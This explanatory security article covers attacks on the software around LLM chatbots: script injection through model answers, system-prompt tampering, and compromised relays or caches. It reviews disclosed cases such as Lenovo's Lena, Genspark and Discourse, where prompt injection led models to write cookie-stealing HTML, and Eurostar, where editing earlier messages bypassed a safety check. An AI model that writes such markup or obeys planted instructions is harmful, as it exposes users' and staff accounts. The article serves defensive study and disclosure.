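# Attacks on the output-handling layer of LLM services: script injection into responses and system-prompt tampering

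## How a chatbot's answer reaches the screen

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. The rest of a chatbot, the output-handling layer, is ordinary software that collects the user's question, adds the operator's instructions, sends both to the model, saves the reply and displays it. An attacker who influences or controls this layer may be able to run scripts in other people's browsers or change the answers that everyone receives.

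Most of the weaknesses involved are older than language models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, place the model between the page the user sees and the services behind it, and argue that it usually creates no new low-level flaw. Instead, it turns an attacker's plain-language text into output such as a database query or a fragment of a web page, which an older component then handles unsafely.

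### From the browser to the model

Marlow Parcels, a fictional delivery company, has a customer-service chatbot on its website. Dana, a customer who has signed in, types that her parcel is four days late and asks whether she can have the postage back.

Dana's browser runs an HTML and JavaScript page from Marlow's web server. The page sends her question over an encrypted connection to Marlow's application server. Dana can read and alter anything her browser sends, so Marlow's developers cannot assume that a request matches what the page would have sent. The developers can change the page for everyone, and so can any outside supplier whose code the page loads.

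The application server assembles most of the model's input. It identifies Dana, looks up her parcel and fetches the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and goes to the model with every user's question. Marlow's system prompt might specify a friendly tone, a postage refund for parcels more than three days late, and a telephone number for complaints. The server's administrators can read all of this, and anyone who can change the server's code can change any text that passes through it.

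The server reads the system prompt from a prompt store, which may be a file in the program's source code, a row in a database that managers edit through an admin page, or a configuration service. The choice of store determines who can alter the text. In its developer documentation, OpenAI recommends keeping production prompts in application code, where a change goes through code review, tests and the normal deployment process. (It has also let developers keep reusable prompts on its own servers, a service it plans to shut down on November 30, 2026.) OpenAI's reasons concern managing changes in general, but the same review would also let a second person see a malicious edit. A database is more convenient for Marlow's managers, but everyone with write access to one table can rewrite the prompt, possibly without anyone else reviewing the change.

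Before calling the model, the server may check a semantic cache, which stores answers and reuses them for similar questions. If another customer asked about late parcels an hour ago, the server may send Dana that customer's answer without passing her question to the model. Anyone who can write to the cache can therefore control the answer she gets.

If the cache holds nothing suitable, the request goes to the company that runs the model, often through a relay. A relay, also called a router, gateway or proxy, is a service between an application and a model provider that reads and forwards both prompts and answers. It gives Marlow one address and one bill for several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the relay also has access to all the text that passes through it. Web encryption protects text between two endpoints, and the relay is an endpoint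 because it ends the encrypted session with its client and opens a separate one to the provider. The prompt and the answer are both readable inside the relay, so its operator can copy or rewrite either. Marlow's server cannot determine from the outside whether it has received the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

### Why one stored prompt governs many conversations

The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the provider receives the system prompt again with each question. Applications normally resend the whole conversation too, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes for developers who build on its Claude models. When Dana asks a follow-up, Marlow's server sends the system prompt, her first question, the first answer and the new question together. The earlier answers need not have come from the model, since Anthropic lets developers write them. Somebody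 who edits the conversation history therefore changes what the model receives as its own earlier statements, and this may change Dana's next answer.

Providers can keep the history instead. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and longer if they belong to a stored conversation. Anthropic is testing threads that expire five minutes after the last request. In both cases the provider holds another copy of the history, but Marlow may still have to send the system prompt with each request, because OpenAI's instructions field applies only to the request that includes it.

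Every request uses the same stored system prompt, so a single edit affects every customer who asks a question afterwards, without anyone retraining the model. If the server rereads the stored prompt for each request, the edit also affects conversations already under way. Operators rely on this to make legitimate changes. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes how the company's web, desktop and mobile apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and how Anthropic revises the text from time to time.

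The stored text also takes priority over anything Dana can type. OpenAI gives developers' messages priority over users' messages, and compares the developer's messages to a function in a computer program and the user's to the function's inputs. If somebody changes "three days" to "thirty days" in Marlow's prompt, Dana will not get her postage back, and arguing with the chatbot probably won't help.

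### From the model's text to the page

The model's answer travels back through the relay to the application server. The server usually saves it in the conversation history, and perhaps in the cache, and sends it to Dana's browser, often piece by piece as the model produces it.

Other people may open the saved copy. At Marlow, the complaints staff read transcripts. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes an extreme case, a chatbot from the Alan Turing Institute. Only the server stores the history, which the browser page displays. The developers left sign-in out of this proof of concept, so every visitor can see every conversation.

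The last component is the renderer, the code that turns the model's text into what the user sees. Models commonly write Markdown, a light notation in which, for instance, asterisks mark bold type, and the renderer converts it into HTML. Many renderers have further features. The ready-made chat page in *Flama* (2026), a Python framework for putting models online, also typesets mathematics, draws diagrams from written descriptions and colours program code. Each feature adds a converter that processes text the operator did not write. Anyone who controls the renderer can show Dana anything, regardless of the model's output.

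A web page can insert a chatbot's answer as plain text or as HTML. If the page inserts it as plain text, the browser displays the characters without interpreting any of them as markup. If the page inserts it as HTML, the browser parses it and turns any markup into page elements, such as headings, images, or elements that trigger JavaScript. MDN's *Element*, a page of Mozilla's reference site for web developers, describes the property that pages use to insert HTML as probably the most common route for script injection. Browsers do not run script elements inserted this way, but other elements can still start JavaScript, so a filter that strips only script tags will miss them.

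Developers have several defences at this point. Output encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning in the destination, so the browser displays the text instead of executing it. Sanitising parses the HTML and removes every element and attribute not on an approved list. A content security policy (CSP), sent by the site, restricts which scripts may run and which addresses the page may contact.

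### Why an injected script has the visitor's access

Cross-site scripting (XSS) means getting a trusted site to run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser. The harm comes from how websites recognise signed-in users.

When Dana signed in, Marlow's server checked her password and sent back a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser keeps. In the usual sequence, described in MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, the cookie contains a session ID, the browser returns it automatically with later requests, and the server looks up the ID to decide whose page to send. Such a cookie is called a session cookie. (MDN also uses the term in a narrower sense, for any cookie without an expiry date.) The server identifies Dana only by this ID, so anyone who presents it gets access to her account.

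Under the rule defined in MDN's *Same-origin policy*, a browser restricts what a script from one site can do with material from another, so a script on a stranger's website cannot ordinarily read Dana's account page at Marlow. An injected script escapes this restriction because it runs inside Marlow's own page, where the browser treats it as Marlow's code. According to MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, it can then do anything the site's own code can do, including changing what the page displays and sending requests with the user's credentials.

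Marlow can set the session cookie to HttpOnly, as MDN recommends, which prevents a script from reading the session ID and sending it to an attacker. The browser still attaches the cookie to requests that the script sends from Dana's page, so the script could look up her address or redirect her parcel while the page is open. If the script runs in the page of one of Marlow's complaints clerks, it has the clerk's access, which may cover every customer.

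How many people an attack reaches depends on whether the site saves the attacker's text. *Types of XSS*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, defines reflected XSS as an attack in which the site immediately returns unsafe input in its response without storing it. In stored XSS, the site saves the script, which runs for each person who later opens the page.

The distinction between reflected and stored XSS still applies to a chatbot, even though the model stands between the input and the page. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian class a demonstration on DeepSeek's chat interface as reflected because the harmful answer appeared at once in the same chat. They add that it would become stored XSS if a site kept such an answer as a support ticket, report or chat history entry and later showed it to another user without sanitising it. For a reflected attack on Dana, the attacker must get text into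 a request she makes herself, for example through a document she asks the chatbot to summarise. In a stored attack, the harmful answer can remain in a transcript until a clerk opens it.

OWASP also separates flaws in the server's code from flaws in the page's own JavaScript, and either kind can be reflected or stored. Many chat pages use JavaScript to insert answers as they arrive, so a security review that covers only Marlow's server could miss a flaw in that script.

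### Three positions for an attacker

The easiest position for an attacker to reach is influence over what the model writes. The attacker gets it through prompt injection, which means supplying text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. This takes no special access to Marlow's systems. The attacker can type the text into the chat box like any customer, or leave it in a delivery note or a web page that the chatbot will later retrieve.

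Cross-site scripting is a case of software treating data as instructions, an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in comments reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. A web developer can mark a chatbot's answer as plain text, and the browser will treat it that way. Language models, however, do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and attempts to mark the two apart are added on top of the model, according to the NCSC's *prompt injection is not sql injection*. Because users can steer what a model writes, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing its output along unchecked to giving users indirect access to whatever system receives it.

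To run a script in a clerk's browser through prompt injection, an attacker needs the model to write the harmful text, the server to save it, the renderer to let it through as active HTML, and the clerk to open the transcript. Whether the model writes the text depends partly on which model Marlow uses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models with a related attack, which manipulates a chatbot into making web requests from the operator's server, and found large differences in how readily the models complied. Their experiment did not involve scripts in browsers, so it is only indirect evidence here.

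System-prompt tampering means changing the stored or transmitted system prompt without authority, so that later answers change. At Marlow, the attacker might use a manager's stolen password, a flaw in the admin page or loose permissions on the database, or might be a disgruntled employee. An attacker with write access to the prompt store does not have to trick the model, because the altered text arrives in the place reserved for the operator's instructions and the model cannot distinguish it from text the operator wrote. The attacker could change the telephone number for complaints and wait for customers to call.

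A model may still not follow an instruction in an altered system prompt if it was trained to refuse it, and the altered prompt can cause a script to run in someone's browser only if the renderer is also unsafe. But the prompt can send customers to the wrong telephone number without any flaw in the renderer, because the chatbot is meant to display telephone numbers.

In the remaining position, the attacker controls a relay, a cache or the display code. An attacker might run the relay that Marlow has chosen, or break into it. Controlling the cache takes only write access, while controlling the display code requires the ability to publish changes to Marlow's page or to a software library that the page loads. Customers can then get the attacker's text even if the model works correctly. A relay can replace the telephone number after the model has finished generating the answer. The cache can send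 Dana a planted entry without any call to the model. Altered display code already runs as Marlow's own script, so the attacker doesn't need an XSS flaw to act with each visitor's access.

The system prompt also passes through the relay on its way to the model, so the relay's operator can change it in transit and cause the model to write the altered answers. Marlow could then check its stored prompt, find it unchanged, and still be giving customers the wrong number.

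## What threat models say about the value of this position

A threat model describes what an attacker could do to a system, from what position, and what they would gain. Some threat models for LLM applications treat the software around the model as a separate target. For example, OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* discusses attackers who alter a live model's parameters, and notes that compromising the model's input or output logic can also change its behaviour.

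The argument that the output-handling layer is a high-value target rests on four claims: one change reaches many users, it takes effect after safety training has shaped the model's response, users trust the service's name, and they may be unable to see the change. Each claim is true of only some attacks.

### Reach, training, trust and visibility

Marlow's customers all share one system prompt, so whoever edits it affects all of them. A single edit can also change more than it used to. Hwang (2025), in a newsletter on business uses of AI, argues that companies are moving business logic from program code into prompts, which have begun to resemble staff procedure manuals.

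A tampered system prompt reaches fewer users if the operator keeps a separate prompt for each client or tries each new version on a small share of traffic first. An injected script reaches only the people whose browsers load it. A prompt edit can also reach every user while changing very few answers, since a false phone number for complaints affects only those who ask how to complain.

The claim about safety training is strictly true only of changes made to a finished answer, such as those a relay can make. Training still matters when the system prompt is tampered with. If the new prompt tells Marlow's chatbot to collect customers' passwords, a well-trained model might well refuse. If the prompt only changes a telephone number, the model has no reason to refuse, because it has no independent record of the old number, and its training to follow the operator's instructions helps the attacker.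 The claim is weakest for scripts that arrive through prompt injection, because the model has to write them itself.

The assumptions these threat models make about trust go beyond the evidence they present. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list of LLM risks provides some indirect evidence. Practitioners voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, while the incident record put it near the top, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. Wrong answers therefore seem to cause harm more often than specialists expected, but the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of a familiar company name. People can also check some answers elsewhere, as Dana can check her postage refund against Marlow's published terms. An injected script doesn't depend on her trust in the chatbot, because her browser runs the code either way.

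Dana sees the answer but not the prompt behind it, and she can't tell by looking whether a telephone number in it is wrong. Marlow's staff are better placed to detect tampering because they can log every edit to the prompt or compare the live text with an approved copy. Some changes are also hard to miss. If the chatbot starts refusing every refund, the complaints staff will probably hear about it within a day. Narrow changes are the most likely to survive for weeks, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to give up some of the reach that made the position attractive.

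### What OWASP's list covers

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is probably the most widely used list of these risks. The 2025 edition includes Improper Output Handling (LLM05), defined as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's outputs before they pass to other components and systems. The listed consequences range from a script running in a visitor's browser to an attacker's code running on the operator's server.

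OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which concerns people depending too heavily on the accuracy and appropriateness of what a model writes. If Marlow's chatbot promises Dana a refund that doesn't exist and she believes it, that is overreliance. Improper output handling occurs when the page runs markup in the chatbot's answer as code, whether or not Dana believes the answer.

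One of OWASP's examples describes an application that displays a model's output without sanitising it, so that a crafted prompt leads to a script running in a victim's browser. OWASP attributes this to insufficient validation of prompts, which obscures the role of output handling. Better checks on prompts might have stopped that particular attack, but encoding the output would have stopped the script whatever the prompt, which is the reason for having a separate entry on output.

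OWASP (2026) published a newer edition of its list on August 3, with Improper Output Handling tenth and last. The risk was second in an earlier edition, where OWASP's *LLM02* called it Insecure Output Handling. The entry's scope has grown, and Invicti reports that it now explicitly includes terminals that interpret control codes in a model's text and renderers that automatically fetch outside resources such as images. Automatic fetching can leak data without any script, because an image's address can contain private text, which the browser sends to whoever owns that address. Invicti attributes the lower rank to other risks becoming more urgent. That may be right, but a ranking alone can't establish whether this risk has shrunk or others have grown.

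System-prompt tampering doesn't fit the list well, because a false telephone number can do harm even when the output is handled correctly. None of the ten titles in the 2026 edition mentions unauthorised changes to a prompt. The nearest entry, Hidden Context Exposure, covers attackers who read the system prompt and other material that users don't normally see. Marlow could therefore check every entry on the list without asking who can edit its prompt.

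### Old flaws reached through a model

The taxonomy in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's 2026 paper is more specific about the path an attack takes. They define LLM-mediated web attacks as those in which an attacker's input passes through an application that contains a language model and reaches a component that web attackers have long targeted. They describe eight kinds, each named after the older flaw at the end of that path. They constructed three of these by analogy, while earlier research or public reports describe real exploitation of the other five in detail.

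| Older flaw | How the attack works when a model is involved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The model writes a database query and the database runs it | Documented |
| Cross-site scripting | The model writes HTML and the page treats it as active markup | Documented |
| Server-side template injection | The model writes template code and the server evaluates it while building a page | Documented |
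| Command injection | The model fills in a tool's settings and the tool passes them to the operating system | Documented |
| Insecure direct object reference | The model passes on a record number and the server never checks who may see that record | Documented |
| Cross-site request forgery | A hostile website makes a signed-in user's browser write to the assistant's memory, which the model reads later | Constructed |
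| XML external entity injection | The model writes an XML document and the parser opens files or addresses named in it | Constructed |
| Server-side request forgery | The model supplies a web address and the server fetches it from inside the operator's network | Constructed, then tested |

In one documented case, which could easily have happened at Marlow, a shop's chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who asked about those customers' order numbers. The model simply passed the number to a lookup function, which never checked whose order it was. That check would have prevented the leak whichever model the shop used. The case illustrates Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's argument that the model usually carries an attack to an existing weakness without creating a new one.

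Their experiment gives the claim some support. They built a concert-ticket chatbot with a tool that would fetch any web address, and tried in April 2026 to make seven models send it to internal addresses. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 direct attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in none. The weakness in the tool was identical each time, and only the model's willingness to use it changed. (The researchers ran each set of ten trials inside one conversation, so these are not 40 independent results.)

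Adding a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt stopped every direct attack, but it did not reliably stop instructions hidden in a stored concert review. Llama followed those instructions in ten of ten trials with the list and six of ten without it. A check in the tool's code would not have depended on the model.

An old flaw can go unfixed even when the fix is known. *Output As Payload* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a common division of labour in which the security team checks the model's inputs, the AI team checks its behaviour, and the frontend team owns the code that displays the answer but isn't at the meeting on AI security. The post presents this as a pattern, not a survey finding. It would explain how a company could test its model extensively and still leave the renderer unsafe.

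### Whether a stored prompt is a new kind of asset

The opposing view starts from what an attacker can do once inside. After a security firm reported gaining write access to the system prompts of Lilli, McKinsey's internal chatbot, the vendor Aguardic (2026) argued that the real lesson was that the prompts were writable, not how the firm got in, because an intruder could change how the whole application behaved without altering any code or deploying a new version.

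A sceptic can answer that websites have kept prices, page templates and payment details in databases for decades, and that an intruder who could edit them has always been able to deceive every visitor at once. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian single out one effect as specific to language models, in which a forged request plants false information in an assistant's memory and the harm appears in a later conversation. Even this attack begins with a server that fails to check where a request came from. They also include an agent's configuration among the possible targets. If that configuration holds the system prompt, the forged request tampers with the prompt through the same familiar flaw.

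A prompt is still harder to guard than a price. A program can reject a negative price or hold back one that has changed by more than 10% since yesterday, but there is no comparable rule for distinguishing authorised sentences from unauthorised ones when both are good English. The effects of changing a sentence are also harder to predict than those of changing a price. An edited prompt may alter answers to questions that neither Marlow's developers nor the attacker thought of, so staff who test the chatbot with a dozen standard questions could easily miss the change.

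The standard references lean towards the older view but don't settle the matter. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses includes an entry for failure to validate the output of generative AI, *CWE-1426*, but MITRE discourages filing real vulnerabilities under it. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security and language models. They argue that language models amplify old web flaws and also bring risks that conventional web-security frameworks miss, such as misinformation and models with too much freedom to act. However, their table links nine of OWASP's ten risks to existing entries in MITRE's catalogue, leaving only misinformation without one. For example, it links Improper Output Handling to the long-standing failure to encode output properly.

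The two sides mostly address different questions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian are right about how attackers get in, and therefore about the repairs, which are to check permissions, encode output and validate requests. Aguardic is right about what an intruder gains, and therefore about which parts of the system deserve the strictest protection. A team that accepts only the first argument may guard its prompt store no better than any other database table, and one that accepts only the second may buy a product to monitor its prompts but leave an ordinary vulnerability in the admin page. Singh and colleagues include both prompt integrity protection and output isolation in their proposed defences, which seems the sensible combination.

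### Comparing a tampered prompt with an injected script

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a service answers 500,000 questions a month, a realistic figure given that McKinsey reports more than that many prompts a month for Lilli. An attacker alters the system prompt and the operator takes 10 days to notice. In a 30-day month, the service answers about 167,000 questions in that time. The altered prompt accompanies all of them, but the edit concerns a narrow subject and changes only 2% of the answers:

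500,000 × (10 ÷ 30) × 0.02 ≈ 3,300 altered answers

Elsewhere on the same service, an attacker gets a script into one shared conversation page. Two hundred people open the page, and 60% of them are signed in:

200 × 0.60 = 120 signed-in sessions

On these figures, the tampered prompt alters nearly 28 answers for every session the script captures, but the ratio is a poor measure of harm because an altered answer and a captured session are not equivalent. Several of the 3,300 answers may go to the same person, and each does damage only if somebody believes it and acts on it. If that happens with one answer in fifty, about 67 do damage. The script gains each visitor's access as soon as the page opens, without anyone having to believe or act on an answer.

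The harm from script injection depends more on what the compromised accounts contain and can do than on how many there are. If all 120 visitors have only a few old chats in their accounts, the harm may be slight, and 3,300 false answers about medicine doses would be far worse. But if one of the 120 is an employee who is allowed to edit the system prompt, the script can also tamper with the system prompt in the employee's name.

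The two attacks also leave different damage after they are stopped. Restoring the system prompt prevents new false answers, but saved transcripts and caches may still supply old ones. An injected script stops running when the shared page is removed, but the removal doesn't reverse a payment or recover data the script has already sent out.

The estimate for the tampered prompt also depends heavily on its assumptions. For the same service and traffic, the attacker alters about 330 answers if the operator notices within a day, but about 167,000, some 500 times as many, if the edit affects every answer for the full 10 days. To get a useful estimate, an operator would do best to find out how quickly its own staff would notice a change.

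### Frequency and damage

None of this reasoning shows how often such attacks happen or how much damage they have done. OWASP tried to include some evidence in the 2026 edition of its ranking. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of these had enough detail to classify. The records counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners counted for the rest.

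Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams fight it hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it, victims seldom noticed, or people filed the results under older names. For example, a script that reaches a page through a chatbot may well be recorded as plain cross-site scripting.

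Even a complete set of records would not give an attack rate without the number of services at risk, and entries in vulnerability databases often describe flaws that researchers found and reported before anyone used them. System-prompt tampering is especially likely to go uncounted because it is hard to notice, which is also why it appeals to attackers. Marlow's customers could ring the wrong number for months, and no database would have an entry for the attack unless somebody traced the number back to the prompt.

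## Vulnerability reports: scripts and links in responses that other people open

A vulnerability report describes a flaw that someone, usually a researcher, found in a particular product. These reports are much more detailed than the incident counts behind OWASP's ranking, because a researcher generally has to make an attack work before describing it. But researchers mostly attack their own accounts and pages. A report can therefore show that a flaw existed and that an attacker could have used it, without showing how many other products share the flaw or whether it ever harmed anyone.

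An attacker gains little by running a script in their own browser (self-XSS), because they already have all the access the script would get. To gain much, they need the model's answer to reach someone else, and the reports differ mainly in how that happens.

### Lenovo's support chatbot

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), one of the fullest public accounts, describes an attack on the customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website. Researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, sent Lena a single prompt of about 400 characters. It began with an ordinary question about a laptop, then told Lena to include HTML in the answer, in the format that Lenovo's web server expected. The HTML called for an image that didn't exist and told the browser to send the page's cookies to an attacker's server when the image failed to load.

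Lenovo's chatbot, Lena, generated the HTML. The server saved the answer in the conversation history, and the chat page treated it as active markup, so anyone who loaded the conversation had their cookies sent out. An attacker could then ask to speak to a human. When a support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser would run the same script and send out the agent's cookies. With those, the attacker could log in to the support system as the agent, without a username or password, and perhaps read other customers' chats.

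This is the same attack as the one on Marlow's complaints clerk, but on a real product, and here the attacker could bring in a member of staff by asking for one. A script could read cookies, so at least some of them must have lacked the HttpOnly setting.

It is less clear how far the researchers went. Cybernews reports that they captured active session cookies, but describes logging in to the support system only as something an attacker could do. It adds that an attacker might also be able to run system commands and install backdoors, which the researchers did not attempt. That would have required another flaw, because a script in a web page can't normally run commands on the computer that displays it. A later article in the trade publication CX Today made the attack sound more complete. In *Yellow.ai’s Own Chatbot Got Tricked Into Generating Malicious Code, Reports*, Willing (2025) wrote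 that the Lena flaw let the researchers hijack support agents' live cookies to gain access to sensitive company information.

The researchers found the flaw on July 22, 2025 and told Lenovo the same day, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. Lenovo acknowledged the report on August 6 and had mitigated the flaw by August 18. In a reply quoted in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In*, Lenovo confirmed the cross-site scripting vulnerability and thanked the researchers for a disclosure that let it deploy a fix "without putting our customers at risk".

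Lenovo's statement gives no details of the fix. It also doesn't mention whether anyone searched the saved conversations for scripts that other people had planted before July 22, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the flaw had victims.

Cybernews blames Lenovo for sanitising neither what users typed nor what Lena wrote. Failing to sanitise the output was the more important failure. An input filter might have caught the HTML in this prompt, but an attacker could have described the same page element in words and had the model write the code.

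### Yellow.ai and the word "reflected"

The following month, Cybernews reported a similar flaw in the chatbot of Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service chatbots to businesses. Its clients include Sony, Hyundai, Domino's and Logitech. Cybernews and the trade press called the flaw reflected XSS.

The attack as described fits OWASP's definition of stored XSS rather than reflected XSS. According to Daily Security Review's *Security Flaw in Yellow.ai Chatbot Allowed Cookie Theft and Account Hijacking*, the chatbot wrote the harmful HTML, the service stored it in the conversation history, and a support agent's browser ran it when the agent later opened the chat. SC Media's *Yellow.ai chatbot vulnerability puts cookies at risk* also uses the word "reflected" but describes harm in a later conversation with a human agent. The most likely explanation is that the same answer was reflected immediately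 in the attacker's own chat and also stored in the history for the agent to open.

If a report labels the flaw "reflected", a developer may fix the page where customers chat and never check the separate screen where staff read old conversations. That fix also leaves the harmful answers in the database, where another program may later display them unsafely.

Yellow.ai didn't acknowledge the disclosure, but it changed the chatbot so that any code it writes appears as plain text. Daily Security Review warns that some risk remains because the chatbot can still explain how to write harmful code. That risk is separate from script injection, since code displayed as text doesn't run in the reader's browser.

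After publication, Yellow.ai told CX Today that the researchers had attacked an experimental demonstration on its corporate website, and that its production systems have different security settings. Cybernews had been unable to tell whether clients' chatbots had the same flaw. If the company is right, the finding may not be evidence of a risk to Sony's or Domino's customers. The demonstration would have exposed support agents only if some of them read its conversations.

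### Shared pages and missing access checks

Besides support desks, answers can reach a second person through chatbots that let users publish a conversation at a web address. Anyone who opens the address loads the saved answers. *Wormable Stored XSS in Genspark AI Chat*, a researcher's own account of a flaw in the AI service Genspark, shows that an attacker needs little else. It describes a prompt that got a model to repeat a piece of HTML exactly, outside the formatting that would have marked it as a code sample. Genspark's page then inserted the answer without encoding or sanitising it.

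The script ran again when the researcher reloaded the conversation, so the service had stored it. It also ran when the researcher opened the shared link in a private browser window without being logged in, so it would run for other people who opened the link. The researcher used the script to display the cookies it could read and to draw a fake login form on Genspark's own page, but reports no account takeover.

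Genspark let users choose among models, and the researcher chose Gemini 3 Pro, noting that others, such as Claude, were less likely to comply. When a service offers this choice, its more restrictive models provide little protection, because the attacker can pick the model most likely to comply and the people who later open the page have no say in that choice.

"Wormable" in the title is an overstatement. A worm spreads by copying itself, so a worm on Genspark would have needed a script that made each visitor's account publish new infected conversations. The researcher showed that one conversation could affect everyone who opened it, but the attacker would still have had to distribute the link. Genspark confirmed the flaw on December 17, 2025, the day after receiving the report, and deployed a fix by the end of the month. It rewarded the researcher with a month of its premium service.

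A test by the security firm Quarkslab showed that these attacks don't require a share button. A customer hired the firm to attack its live system, and Quarkslab later reproduced the flaws in a mock medical chatbot so that it could publish them without identifying the customer. The replica used a different model because the original was no longer available, but Quarkslab emphasises that it carried out the original attack on the real service.

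Quarkslab reports that the researchers began with a low-privilege account. They got the model to write active HTML, which ran in their own conversation because the page displayed it unsafely and had no proper CSP. The session cookie lacked HttpOnly, so the script could read it. At that point they could steal only their own session.

Then they found that each conversation had a predictable address and that the server never checked who was requesting it, so any signed-in user with the address could open the conversation. The shop chatbot that leaked customers' details lacked the same check, but in this case the attacker wanted other people to open the attacker's own conversation and sent them the link. A doctor who opened it would give the attacker access to patients' records, and an administrator would give the attacker access to the whole platform.

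Quarkslab recommends checking who owns a conversation, but puts more weight on treating every model answer as untrusted and encoding it before display. That priority makes sense because an ownership check wouldn't protect the most valuable target, an administrator with permission to review flagged conversations. It would only stop one patient from opening another's conversation, or a doctor from following a stranger's link.

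Eurostar's chatbot had two of the same weaknesses, but the evidence for an attack on another person is much weaker. The security firm Pen Test Partners published its findings on December 22, 2025, after Eurostar had fixed the flaws. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the chatbot checked only the latest message for safety, so a user could bypass the check by editing earlier messages. The researchers could make it display their own HTML and links. The server also accepted conversation and message IDs without verifying that they belonged to the user.

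Together, these flaws might have let an attacker plant a script in another customer's conversation. Hackread describes that as a possibility, and the researchers had demonstrated the HTML only in their own chat window. They had good reason to stop there, because testing it on a real customer's conversation would have meant attacking that customer. The chain is plausible, but outsiders have no demonstration of the step from the researchers' own chat to another customer's.

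According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said in its defence that the chatbot had no connection to customer accounts or internal platforms, and that customer information stayed behind a login. This limits what the model could have looked up and revealed, but it matters less for an injected script, which gets its access from the page it runs in. If the chatbot shared a page with a signed-in customer's account, the script would already have been behind the login. Eurostar's argument is much stronger if the chatbot ran on a separate public page.

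The disclosure dispute also affected how long the flaws stayed open. Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar on June 11, 2025 and got no response. After following up for weeks, it reached the company's head of security through LinkedIn on July 7. Eurostar had outsourced its reporting process around the same time and had no record of the warning. At one point Eurostar accused the researchers of blackmail, even though it had published a policy inviting people to report flaws.

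### Forum posts and other people's text

In all these cases the attacker talks to the chatbot. Attacks on some products don't require this, because the products feed a model text that the public has posted. The attacker writes an ordinary-looking post and waits for someone else's software to give it to the model.

Discourse, an open-source discussion platform, can use a model to triage posts. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27740* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, Discourse trusted the model's raw output and displayed it as HTML in the review queue. An attacker could write a post containing a prompt injection that made the model output a script. When an administrator or moderator opened the queue to review the flagged post, the script ran in their browser.

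This may be the neatest route in any of the reports, because the attacker doesn't have to send anyone a link or ask to speak to a human. The forum's moderation process sends the post to staff for review. Only staff open the review queue, so nearly everyone whose browser runs the script has more access than the attacker.

The AI module for Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, had a related flaw. Drupal (2025) states in its advisory that the module didn't sufficiently filter a model's responses, so an attacker could place prompt injections in user-generated content that the model took in as context. The person using the site's AI chat would presumably see the answer, though the advisory doesn't specify this.

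The flaw in new-api, software for running a relay, could be triggered without tricking the model. According to the project's advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-299V-8PQ9-5GJQ* (2026), someone using the test page, or playground, could ask a model for a web page that redirects visitors to Google. The playground's preview ran the page the model wrote, which sent the user's own browser to Google. The advisory identifies the danger as an altered model service that returns code nobody asked for. Whoever controls an upstream provider or relay could then run scripts in the playground user's browser, regardless of what the model wrote. Because the chat is saved, the script runs again when the user reopens it.

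A secondary write-up, CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-25802* (2026), makes the vulnerability sound worse. It describes indirect prompt injection and lists session hijacking among the effects. Session hijacking would involve a loss of confidentiality, but the project's severity rating records none. That rating may be too low, but the project's demonstration only redirected a browser. CVE Reports is more useful on the repair, which moved the preview into a sandboxed frame, a part of the page where the browser blocks scripts.

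Lists of "AI chatbot XSS" also include flaws in which the model plays no part. OSV's *CVE-2026-24399* (2026) concerns ChatterMate, a framework for building chatbots, which executed HTML or JavaScript supplied as chat input. Developers made the same kind of mistake with guestbooks and comment forms long before language models. A more cautious model wouldn't have helped, because the harmful text was already in the user's message.

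| Product | Text that the browser executed | Who was exposed | What fixed it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal AI module (CVE-2025-13981) | The model's answer, after the model had read an attacker's content | Probably the person using the AI chat | Versions 1.0.7, 1.1.7 and 1.2.4 | Drupal |
| Discourse (CVE-2026-27740) | The model's output on a flagged post | Administrators and moderators who opened the review queue | Versions 2026.1.2, 2026.2.1 and 2026.3.0-latest.1; switching off AI triage was a temporary workaround | OSV |
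| new-api (CVE-2026-25802) | A web page that the model wrote, run in a preview | The person using the playground, and again on reopening the chat | Version 0.10.8-alpha.9, with a sandboxed preview | GitHub |
| ChatterMate (CVE-2026-24399) | The message that somebody typed into the chat | Anyone whose browser processed the message; the record names no role | Version 1.0.9 | OSV |

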